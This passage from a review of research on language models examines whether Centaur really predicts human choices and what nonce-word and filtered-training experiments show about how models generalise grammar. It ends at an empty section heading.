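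Centaur did significantly better on every task with the original text than with any altered version. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but suggest that the original text may have helped because it resembled the training data. Their experiments show that a model can score highly without understanding the task, but not that Centaur ignores the task when the text describes it. It would help to know how well people can predict choices from the same stripped text, but Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's developers had not given people even the full text versions of the experiments.

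### The value of knowing past choices

Much of Centaur's advantage seems to come from seeing a person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated these choices from information about the task. Centaur still beat the specialised models on some tasks without a description of the task, but did worse than them on others when it could not see the earlier choices.

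The original Centaur paper contains similar evidence. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues estimated a noise ceiling, the best score a model should be able to reach given the randomness in people's answers. Centaur substantially exceeded it, which was possible because the estimate ignored patterns across a person's choices. When the researchers had Centaur predict each choice without seeing the person's earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half the ceiling.

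Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. People differ in how cautious they are and how often they repeat themselves, so a good predictor should use their past behaviour. Centaur could pick up these individual habits from the record. The specialised models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, whereas psychologists usually fit these models to each person. But if the claim is that Centaur captures how people solve a task, predicting from habits alone is a shortcut, because it doesn't require modelling how people use the information in front of them.

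*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading accurate predictions of a person's next choice can be. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays better until the 50th choice, when the second becomes better, and the person switches after 55 choices. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. But if the same model generates the choices itself, it repeats its first choice every time.

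Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play by itself, adding its own choices to the record instead of a person's. In a task like this one, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The choices it had to match came from a standard learning model, not from people, so this result is clearer evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it differs from humans.

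The other two comparisons used human data. In one game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a specialised model predicted and imitated people better.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game, and reported that it behaved much like people. It earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues instead measured how often it chose the better option as the number of remaining turns changed. A model can match people's average reward without adjusting its behaviour as they do from turn to turn.

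### Later evidence from Centaur's developers

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) reports that Centaur's developers did not respond before publication to its questions about Liu and Ding's findings. In the article, Nai Ding compares Centaur to a student who learns tricks for guessing exam answers. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, thinks the critics have shifted the burden of proof but not refuted the wider project.

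Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) come closest to an answer in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection of experiments and found that its extra training had improved its predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence that Centaur did not just memorise patterns peculiar to the original 160 experiments. It is weaker evidence that Centaur does not rely on past choices, because people's general tendency to repeat their choices would also help it predict behaviour in new tasks.

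In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, one of two later studies that compared Centaur with other models, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models a description of the spaceship task. Without any training on that task, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. This suggests that Centaur's good fit on the task is not evidence that it learned anything special from human choices.

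Centaur's two lead developers, Binz and Schulz, built a much smaller model called CORE (*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, 2026). It combines several established ideas from psychology, such as memories that fade and learning from wrong predictions. CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, though training on the larger collection of experiments may have helped.

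CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, so its success suggests that predicting most of these choices does not require broad knowledge of language. Binz and Schulz call a good fit necessary but not sufficient for a model of human cognition. When they ran CORE without human choices to follow, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies. It did worst on language and social judgement and, unlike people, detected ungrammatical sentences no better than chance.

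### Which parts of the text matter

The most detailed test of what such models use comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller language models on Centaur's data and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments, far more than the four that Liu and Ding used. To compare experiments, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

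retention = (ln k − surprisal with stripped text) / (ln k − surprisal with full text)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the surprisal of a model that gives each response the same probability. With two responses, ln k is 0.693. If the average surprisal is 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 with the stripped text, retention is 0.203/0.243, or about 0.84. These are the averages for eight models:

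| Text the models received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the possible responses; details replaced by phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the possible responses and the past choices | −0.26 |

The models lost little accuracy without the instructions, as in Liu and Ding's experiments. They lost almost all of it when the input left out what people had been shown and the results of their choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone cannot explain the models' accuracy. Past choices did explain much of it on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, so those tasks seem unusual.

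A model that lacked information could still score zero by giving every response the same probability. These models scored below zero, probably in part because they had never seen such text in training. The experiment therefore shows that they normally use the details of the task, but a new model trained only on past choices might score much higher than −0.26. Oh and Gobet also did not run this test on Centaur itself, which is five times the size of their largest model.

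They then shuffled the earlier trials in two experiments. In one, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the trials are unrelated. Shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In the other, people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, and each offer depends on their previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions, as it should. A model that just continued the latest run of key presses would have been affected by the order in both experiments.

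## Invented words on which competing explanations disagree

Researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar words by inventing some. The classic example is the wug test, which Jean Berko devised for children in 1958. As Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, the children were shown a made-up character with the sentence "This is a wug." They then saw two of them and had to finish the sentence "Now there are two …" The children couldn't have remembered the answer, "wugs", because they had never heard the word.

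Language models have seen so much text that recall could easily explain their preferences among ordinary words. A model that prefers "keys" to "keyes" may simply have stored "keys". An invented word, which linguists call a nonce word, rules out recall as long as the tested form is also missing from the training data. A learner could still get "wugs" either from a rule for plurals or by analogy with similar words, such as "bugs" and "mugs".

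Invented words can also make a model look worse than it is. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word endings, cites earlier evidence that language models sometimes answer with a form of a common real word instead of a form of the invented one. A model may therefore fail even if it has learned the ending. MORFES uses real but mostly uncommon words, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that a model is recalling a memorised form.

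### Rules and analogies

In this debate, a rule depends only on certain stated properties of a word, while an analogy compares the new word with similar words in memory. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, give the example of the invented verb "spling". The rule "add -ed to form the past tense" treats all verbs alike and produces "splinged", but people often judge the past tense to be "splang", which follows the pattern of "sing" and "ring".

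Rules and analogies can both give right answers for new words, so an analogy is not necessarily a shortcut. But an analogy's answer depends on which known words the new one resembles, so predicting a model's mistakes requires knowing which method it uses. Hofmann and colleagues point out that most earlier research could not show this, because it tested regular patterns such as subject-verb agreement, where rules and analogies predict the same answers.

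### Nouns in -ity and -ness

English has two common suffixes for turning adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in -able usually take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"). Adjectives in -ive and -ous vary more. Hofmann and colleagues used this variation to study GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They chose it because its training text, a collection called the Pile, is public. They could therefore give the adjectives and nouns in that text to two much simpler models from cognitive science:

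- The rule model starts from pairs such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity" and merges them into increasingly general rules. It records how accurate each rule is. For a new adjective, it applies the most accurate rule that fits.
- The analogy model has no rules. It stores every adjective, adds up the new adjective's similarity to those with a noun in -ity, does the same for -ness, and picks the suffix with the higher total.

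Each model came in two versions. One counts word types, so each noun counts once, however common it is. The other counts word tokens, meaning occurrences, so a noun that appears 1,000 times counts 1,000 times. (These tokens are whole words, unlike the pieces of text that a language model processes.)

The researchers then generated 50 adjectives for each of the four suffixes and checked that neither the adjectives nor the possible nouns appeared in the Pile. They took GPT-J's preference to be the noun with the higher log-probability and repeated the test with 12 prompts. These figures show how often each simple model made the same choice as GPT-J:

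| Suffix | Invented example | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For invented words ending in -able or -ish, the rule and analogy models always chose the usual suffix, so they matched GPT-J equally well and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. For words ending in -ive or -ous, the two models agreed only 54% of the time, so the results could favour one explanation. The analogy model that counts tokens matched GPT-J best for both endings.

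The competing models predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule model's most accurate rule for words in -tive gives "pepulativity". Most similar words also take -ity, since the Pile contains 88 nouns in -ity from adjectives in -lative and only 27 in -ness. The analogy model that counts types therefore also chooses -ity. But "manipulativeness", from the very similar adjective "manipulative", occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity". This neighbour supports both suffixes equally if each noun counts once, but strongly favours -ness if every occurrence counts. The analogy model that counts tokens chose "pepulativeness", and so did GPT-J.

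Hofmann and colleagues conclude that rules cannot produce all of GPT-J's nouns, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On -ive, the best analogy model beat the best rule model by 2.6 percentage points, or about one word in 50, which was not statistically significant. On -ous, the lead was 4.6 points, or about two words in 50. Using 12 prompts makes the result for each word more reliable but doesn't add any words. Even the best simple model disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten, so a different set of rules might match GPT-J better than either the analogy model or the rule model.

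### Do common words get stronger preferences?

GPT-J could still use a rule for the regular suffixes and analogies for the rest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues used real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's preference for that noun as a difference in log-probability. If GPT-J made nouns like "selfishness" by rule and didn't store them, its preference should be as strong for nouns that occur up to ten times as for nouns that occur more than a hundred times.

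For all ten suffixes tested, and with every prompt, the preference was stronger for the common nouns. The effect was smallest for suffixes whose nouns nearly all follow one pattern, and the degree of mixing among a suffix's nouns accounted for 75% of the variation in the effect's size. An analogy model would explain this well, because remembering a particular noun adds little when similar words all follow the same pattern but matters a lot when they conflict.

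This is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but weaker evidence about how it forms new ones. Hofmann and colleagues mention that a model might memorise examples but generalise only by rules. Such a model would also have stronger preferences for common nouns, because its memory would add to the rule. If its rules were less reliable for the mixed suffixes, memory would also have more influence on nouns with those suffixes.

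The assumption that a learner with a rule doesn't store the forms the rule produces comes from a theory of human language, and it may not hold for people either. Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, cite evidence from 1986 that people retrieve common regular forms whole. They also describe an early neural network for the English past tense, in which the same connections encoded both individual verbs and the general pattern. In such a network, it may not make sense to ask whether a form comes from a rule or from memory.

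### Twenty-two speakers

Earlier research suggests that people extend a pattern according to how many different words follow it, not how often those words occur. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 native speakers of English to choose a noun for each invented adjective and treated the majority's choice as correct. They also tested GPT-4.

| Suffix | Rules, types | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
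|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 72% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% |
| -ous | 56% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% |

The analogy model that counts types matched people most closely, and GPT-J did worse than every simple model. GPT-4 did even worse than GPT-J on words ending in -ive and -ous. Hofmann and colleagues think language models depend too heavily on how common individual words are, and that this affects GPT-4, if anything, more than GPT-J.

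The human judgements are an unreliable standard, though. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Hofmann and colleagues explain that each participant judged half of the words, so each word received only 11 judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the speakers' agreement was 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous. Suppose that 60% of all speakers prefer the same noun for any given word, which would produce agreement roughly this low. In a group of 11, the majority would pick that noun about 75% of the time. Two such groups would have the same majority on only 63% of the words (0.754² + 0.246² ≈ 0.63). By this estimate, GPT-J matched people on -ive about as well as another group of people would have.

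GPT-4's scores correspond to 22 and 20 words out of 50. Guessing would give 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so neither score is clearly worse than chance. GPT-4 also took a slightly different test, since the researchers had no access to its probabilities and so asked it directly which noun it preferred. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 counts tokens. The analogy model that counts tokens predicted 80% of GPT-4's choices on -ous but only 50% on -ive.

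Part of the mismatch may come from the participants' variety of English. They usually preferred -ity for adjectives in -ous, whereas more of the nouns formed from such adjectives in the Pile end in -ness. All the participants had university degrees, while much of the Pile is informal writing from the web.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that people and GPT-J differ on real words. People rate a rare word as more familiar if they recognise its parts, as in "precancellation". GPT-J gave rare words of this kind slightly lower probabilities than other rare words. But the two measures may not be comparable, because a word can be easy to recognise and still be unlikely to appear in a text.

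### Newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023, and newer models can sort invented words into grammatical classes. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, invented verbs in short contexts. All three correctly classified every verb as describing either a transfer or a kind of movement. They also recognised 95 to 100% of invented adjectives modelled on words like "asleep", which speakers avoid putting before a noun ("the asleep child").

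Yet the paper's title says that models "do not preempt". In preemption, learners come to avoid one form, such as "the asleep child", because they keep hearing another in its place, such as "the child who is asleep". A model can therefore put an invented word in the right class without using it as speakers would. Correct classification also doesn't show whether the model relies on a rule or on analogy, because it could classify a new adjective by its resemblance to "asleep" and "afraid".

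*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) goes further by replacing whole classes of English words, such as all nouns or all main verbs, with invented ones. It argues that models can abstract away from particular words. Memorised phrases can't easily explain success on such text, but models could still follow familiar patterns in the English words and endings that remain.

Very small models can fail even simpler tests. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports results for models built for a contest in training on limited data. On two wug tests, the correlations between these models' preferences and people's were near or below zero. The models also scored close to chance on BLiMP, so their problem was not specific to invented words.

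### Regular plurals in four languages

Pantelidou and colleagues gave a wug test to six models and to 40 native speakers each of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. They made 30 nouns per language by changing the first consonant of real words, as in "bocket" and "nandy", and asked for the plural. BERT failed almost completely. The other five models, including GPT-4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek, were about as accurate as people overall and more accurate in English. English speakers averaged 84.8%, but some of their errors were slips, such as writing "computer" for "fomputer".

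Pantelidou and colleagues compared two possible explanations for why the models did better in some languages than in others: the number of speakers of each language and a measure of its grammatical complexity. The number of speakers fitted the results better, with an AIC of 277.9 against 290.7 (AIC is a measure of fit on which lower is better). The researchers conclude that performance depends mainly on the amount of training data.

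With only four languages, many other properties could also fit the results. The researchers didn't know the amount of training text in each language, so they used the number of speakers instead. English has by far the most speakers, yet the models did best in Spanish. A statistical model that included a language's complexity, its number of speakers and their interaction fitted better than one with either factor alone. It predicted *higher* accuracy for the more complex of two languages with similar numbers of speakers. Some of the errors in Catalan, the models' worst language, involved only spelling, such as "fronjes" for "fronges".

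The test also provides little evidence about how the models formed the plurals, because all of the expected answers were regular. "Nandies", for example, could come from a rule or from analogy with "candies". One item did separate the two explanations. The researchers had made "sungus" from "fungus", and both people and models sometimes gave the plural "sungi". Analogy with "fungi" would produce this answer, but the researchers counted it as an error because the rule gives "sunguses".

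### Spanish verbs with two stems

Invented words separate explanations more clearly in a study from February 2026. Some Spanish verbs have a special stem in an odd collection of forms. For "poner", "to put", the stem "pong-" appears in the first-person singular of the indicative, the mood for plain statements, and throughout the subjunctive, which expresses things like wishes and doubts:

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
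|---|---|---|
| I | **pong**o | **pong**a |
| you | pones | **pong**as |
| he or she | pone | **pong**a |

In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer to produce verb forms letter by letter. Three of them treated grammatical labels, such as "first person" and "singular", as unordered. On real verbs missing from the training data, these three learned to group the indicative "I" form with the subjunctive forms, even when only 10% of the training verbs had the pattern.

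The researchers then used 15 invented verbs from a 2015 experiment with 107 Spanish speakers. Each verb had two stems, such as "bus-" and "but-". The speakers saw two forms and had to produce a third, and the models did the same. The table shows how often they used the expected stem, with the models' results for the training data closest to real Spanish:

| | "I" in the indicative | Subjunctive |
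|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
| Three models with unordered labels | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Other two models | 47–50% | 47–50% |

Three of the models had apparently learned a simpler rule, that the special stem belongs to the subjunctive. Tests on real verbs had not shown this, perhaps because the verbs that were new to the models followed familiar changes. For example, a model that has seen "poner" can handle "tener" ("to have", "tengo") by analogy. The other two models did about as well as picking one of the two stems at random. On average, all five kinds of model beat the speakers' overall accuracy of 33%, so comparing total scores would have hidden the difference.

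Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues say that people do the opposite of the three models. The speakers did prefer the opposite pattern, but only slightly. The 2015 experimenters even argued that this pattern isn't part of speakers' mental grammar, though later work disputes this. The models may have failed to extend a pattern that people barely extend either. The invented verbs also involve consonant changes that don't occur in Spanish, so a model could go wrong because the sounds are unfamiliar, not because it has missed which forms share a stem.

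### New nouns without examples

Invented words can also test what children learn about categories. Young children learn to expect that objects with the same name have the same shape, even when the name is new. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for this expectation in transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters. The training sentences looked like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stood for a shape, a colour and a texture. Blickets always had the same shape, but their colour and texture varied.

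When choosing between two shape words, the models were right 100% of the time for nouns from training and 50 to 52% of the time for new nouns. Cacioli concludes that the models memorised examples without learning the wider principle. But the main test gave no example of the new noun, and both options were shapes, so even a child who fully understood that names go with shapes would have had to guess.

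In a follow-up, Cacioli first gave the models one sentence about a new noun, "zull". The right shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it rose almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a *different* new noun. The models seem to have copied the shape word regardless of the noun. However, their internal representations of the new nouns were barely distinct. Training adjusts the list of numbers that represents each token, but it had never adjusted those for the new nouns. When Cacioli replaced them with the numbers for familiar nouns, the internal representations became distinct.

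GPT-J didn't have this problem with "pepulative", because it splits unknown words into pieces it has seen. Another solution is to give an invented token numbers similar to those of real words, as *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) does in an experiment on "a" and "an".

A separate test is better evidence that Cacioli's models relied on sentence patterns. In one version of the training data, some nouns went with a fixed texture instead of a fixed shape. The models chose the right texture 98 to 100% of the time when the noun appeared in its usual sentence, but only 14 to 24% when they saw the noun alone.

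### Choosing items that separate the explanations

Researchers can find items on which the explanations disagree by simulating each explanation first, as Hofmann and colleagues did with their rule and analogy models. Simulation can also show that a test doesn't separate the explanations.

In a 2026 study, Jian and Manning reported that GPT-2 began to distinguish between classes of verbs (for example, "give" and "sell" versus "go" and "walk") about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that it learns abstract classes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski then applied the same test to simulated learners that store information about each verb separately and cannot generalise. In 85% of runs, one of these learners also seemed to learn the classes first.

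The result came from how the test defined learning. A learner counted as distinguishing the classes if it showed larger differences between classes than within them, however tiny both were. It counted as distinguishing individual verbs only if it showed differences above a fixed size. If all differences start near zero and grow gradually, a learner will usually meet the first requirement earlier, even if it has no abstract classes.

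Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, studied how people and language models draw inferences from new adjective-noun combinations. A typical inference of this kind is that a fake diamond is not a diamond. To find cases that analogy could not explain, they built a model that reasons by analogy with known combinations, and they also asked people to reason that way. Analogy worked for a large share of the combinations. On some of the others, people and language models still reached the same conclusions, even though analogy did not produce them. Ross and colleagues infer that both probably interpret these phrases by combining the meanings of the two words.

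## Removing the evidence from the training data

An invented word can be new to a model even though the pattern it follows is familiar. GPT-J had never seen "pepulative", but it had seen many other nouns in -ity and -ness. To find out whether a model can handle a construction it has never seen, researchers remove that construction from the training text:

1. They write a filter, a program that finds every sentence containing the construction.
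2. They delete those sentences or rewrite them without the construction.
3. They train a model from scratch on the remaining text.
4. They test its preferences on minimal pairs that contain the construction.
5. They compare the results with those of a model trained in the same way on the full text.

Training sentences that contain the construction are direct evidence. Those that lack it but help a model learn it are indirect evidence. If a model still prefers the well-formed sentences after the direct evidence is removed, it can't be recalling examples of the construction. It has either generalised from indirect evidence or had some bias towards the well-formed sentences from the start.

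### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Linguists care about such experiments because of an old argument about children, the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out roughly like this:

1. A child has to find the right grammatical rule among many possible ones.
2. The speech a child hears is limited and noisy, and several of these rules fit it.
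3. Children still reliably arrive at the right rule.
4. It is unclear how a general method of learning could pick out that rule from such speech.
5. Children must therefore have inborn biases, specific to language, that guide them to it.

The standard example is the yes-or-no question. English speakers form one by moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front, rather than the first auxiliary in the sentence ("Will the man who did read the book leave?"). Most questions that children hear fit either rule. By one estimate, fewer than 0.1% of the sentences spoken to children fit only the correct rule. Yet in one experiment, children aged about four and a half to six formed questions like the example correctly 80% of the time.

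Researchers can use a language model to test the fourth step, because it has no built-in grammar and they control every sentence it learns from. If the model learns the rule without direct evidence, inborn knowledge of grammar is not the only possible explanation for children's success.

Without filtering, such tests are hard to interpret. In a talk, Warstadt (2023) pointed out that networks trained only on ambiguous examples usually adopt the surface rule, as many of McCoy and colleagues' networks did. Models that have first learned from ordinary text usually adopt the linguistic rule, but ordinary text contains some direct evidence for that rule. Warstadt therefore planned to compare 48 models trained on filtered or unfiltered versions of written or spoken text, in amounts from 1 million to 1 billion words.

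In 2024 Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied the method to 15 phenomena from BLiMP, with a separate filter for each. Models still learned the phenomena. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of filtering as generally modest.

The filters removed very different amounts of text. The filter for agreement in sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" removed every sentence with a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb, about 18% of the text. The filter for sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" removed less than 0.01%. For a few phenomena, including passives, the filter removed the construction only where it occurred with words from the BLiMP test. Success on those phenomena shows that a model can extend a familiar construction to new words, but not that it can learn the construction without examples.

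### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in Texas", although "a" normally goes with a singular noun. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies this construction because it is rare. The paper's filter found 2,448 cases in a training text of 100 million words, or about 0.02% of the utterances.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. The model had to give each phrase a higher SLOR than all four of its faulty versions. For "a beautiful five days", these would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days".

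| Training text | Phrases the model got right |
|---|---|
| Full text | about 70% |
| All 2,448 cases removed | 47% |
| All cases rewritten in the order "five beautiful a days" | about 43% |

Models that counted sequences of two or four words got every item wrong. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. This is too low because all four comparisons involve the good phrase, so they are not independent. If the five scores were in random order, the good phrase would come first 20% of the time, and 47% is still well above that.

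A model might learn any word order this easily, so the researchers also tested whether the models trained on "five beautiful a days" had learned that order. These models got only 37% right, despite seeing more than 2,000 examples. Models learned the real English construction better from no known examples, so something else in English must support it.

In a final check by hand, the filter found 17 of 18 cases. To see how much a few missed cases could matter, the researchers left 300 examples of a faulty order in the training text. The models' scores hardly changed, so missed cases are unlikely to explain the 47%.

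Misra and Mahowald then looked for the indirect evidence by removing other kinds of sentences as well. Two changes had the largest effects:

- Removing phrases like "a few days", together with sentences that treat a plural measurement as singular ("Five miles is a long way to go"), lowered the scores of the good phrases.
- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. Making the two equally common also lowered the scores.

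Removing the same amount of unrelated text had less effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, even though they look like the most obvious source.

These experiments measured only the score of the good phrase, not whether it still scored higher than its faulty versions. They show that related constructions make "a beautiful five days" more probable, but not that the preference for it over the faulty versions depends on those constructions. Part of the effect is shallow, since the balance between adjectives and numbers after "a" also affected a model that counted four-word sequences.

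The choice of adjective provides stronger evidence of generalisation. People find "a blue five pencils" unacceptable because the colour applies to each pencil, not to the group. Models gave such phrases lower scores even when the filter had removed every case it could find from the training data, so they had learned more than word order.

### Verbs that resist the passive

A learner can also generalise too far. Most English verbs that take an object can be used in the passive, but "One hour was lasted by the meeting" is unacceptable. Never having heard "lasted" in the passive is not enough reason to reject the sentence, because people accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", and few of them have heard "defenestrated" in the passive either.

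Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, studied how models learn these exceptions. They first asked English speakers to rate active and passive sentences from 0 to 100, and kept the ratings of 60 people. On average, passive sentences scored 62 points lower than active ones for verbs of duration such as "last", but only 9 points lower for verbs such as "hit" and "push".

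They then trained five transformers on 100 million words of web text and measured the difference in log-probability between the same active and passive sentences. Across 28 verbs, the models' differences had a correlation of 0.91 with people's, compared with 0.68 for a trigram model. The correlations were lower for individual sentence pairs, at 0.65 and 0.34.

The match also depended on the choice of verbs. On an older set of ratings covering 475 verbs, the transformers' correlation with people was only 0.42. People agreed less with each other in that study, which probably explains some of the difference.

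Linguists have proposed two kinds of indirect evidence that could teach a learner which verbs can't be made passive. The learner may notice that a verb is common in the active but absent from the passive, or that passives suit verbs whose action changes something, as in "drop a cup" but not "last an hour". The two usually go together in ordinary English, so researchers can't easily separate them by studying people.

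Leong and Linzen separated them by editing the training text. "Last" occurred in 723 active sentences and 4 passive ones, a ratio of about 181 to 1. "Drop" occurred in 3,279 active sentences and 1,146 passive ones. They removed all but 18 of the passives of "drop", along with a few active sentences, to give it the same ratio as "last", and did the same with eleven other pairs of verbs. In all twelve cases, the models' preference for the active sentence grew by 2 to 4 points of log-probability. The models' preferences for other verbs did not change significantly.

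Much of this change may simply reflect the new frequencies. Passives of "drop" became about 64 times rarer, and the natural logarithm of 64 is about 4.2, so a model that only reproduced the new frequencies would have shifted by roughly 4.2. Frequency clearly affects the preference, but the change doesn't show that the model had come to treat the passive of "drop" as ungrammatical.

Frequency explains only part of a verb's resistance to the passive. The edited verb became as resistant as its partner in only one of the twelve cases, and in that case only because the partner had become less resistant. In further experiments, Leong and Linzen changed the contexts verbs appeared in and added an invented verb that occurred only in the active. Frequency and meaning each had an effect, but neither alone explained the full difference between verbs like "drop" and verbs like "last".

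### The order of words before a noun

English speakers say "these two fluffy dogs", while "two these dogs" and "fluffy two dogs" sound wrong. The order follows the way the meanings combine. "Fluffy" describes the dogs, "two" counts the fluffy dogs, and "these" picks out that group, so the adjective stands closest to the noun and the demonstrative ("these") furthest away. Linguists call such an order scope-homomorphic. The reverse order, with the noun first, is also scope-homomorphic. In a survey of 576 languages, 82% had a scope-homomorphic order.

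In 2014 Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught people an artificial language using only phrases with one modifier. When people had to form phrases with two modifiers, they preferred the scope-homomorphic order, most strongly when the modifiers were a demonstrative and an adjective. This preference could have come from their experience of English or another language, but later experiments found the same preference even in speakers whose own language has a different order.

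Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave language models a similar problem. They started from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to find sentences in which a noun had more than one modifier (a demonstrative, number or adjective). They replaced each of the 148,367 sentences it found with versions in which every noun had at most one modifier. For example, "these two dogs" would become "these dogs" in one version and "two dogs" in another.

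They trained models of three sizes on this text, with five runs of each size to allow for variation between runs. The test had 150 pairs, 50 for each combination of two modifiers. For each pair, the model was given the beginning of a real sentence and compared the original phrase with a version that had the two modifiers swapped.

| Parameters | Preferred the human order | Mean difference in log-probability | Demonstrative and number ("these two dogs") | Average of the other two combinations |
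|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 1.12 | 94% | 67% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 1.11 | 94% | 63% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 0.87 | 80% | 65% |

Models of all three sizes did significantly better than chance overall. The apparent decline in performance with size was not significant. The larger models were also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, so they had not benefited from their extra parameters.

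One possible explanation is word association. Adjectives tend to go with particular nouns, whereas "these" goes with almost anything. A learner that put the more closely associated word next to the noun would usually produce the human order. Researchers measure association with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log [P(modifier and noun together) / (P(modifier) × P(noun))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. In the training text it averaged 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numbers and 0.82 for demonstratives, which fits the human order. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used the PMI of the words in each test pair to predict the models' choices, the predictions were right only 52 to 54% of the time, so word association does not explain the preference.

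The models' preferences were strongest for a demonstrative and a number, and weakest for a demonstrative and an adjective, the combination for which people's preference is strongest.

The training text still contained some indirect evidence. The filter did not count "the" and "a" as modifiers, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" remained. A model could have learned from them that "the" comes first and treated "these" in the same way. That would still be generalisation from one word to another, but it would not require the model to work out how the meanings combine. This explanation can't account for a preference for "two fluffy dogs" over "fluffy two dogs", and if it were right, we would expect a stronger preference for "these fluffy dogs" than the models showed.

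Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld do not report results for matching models trained on the unaltered text, so we can't tell how much the filtering reduced accuracy. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) studied a related preference in models trained on unfiltered text. They took 9,396 sentences in which a noun had two adjectives, as in "large wooden box", and swapped the adjectives. A model with 70 million parameters preferred the original order in 85.0% of cases, and one with 12 billion preferred it in 91.7%.

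Word counts could explain most of that success, because choosing the order in which the two adjectives appeared more often in the training text gave the right answer 86.8% of the time. Jumelet and colleagues also tested adjective pairs that had not yet appeared in the models' training, and report that the models generalised well to these. The two studies' results are not directly comparable, because Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did not test the order of adjectives. They also treated a run of adjectives as a single modifier, so phrases like "large wooden box" stayed in their training text.

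### Tracing a preference to training sentences

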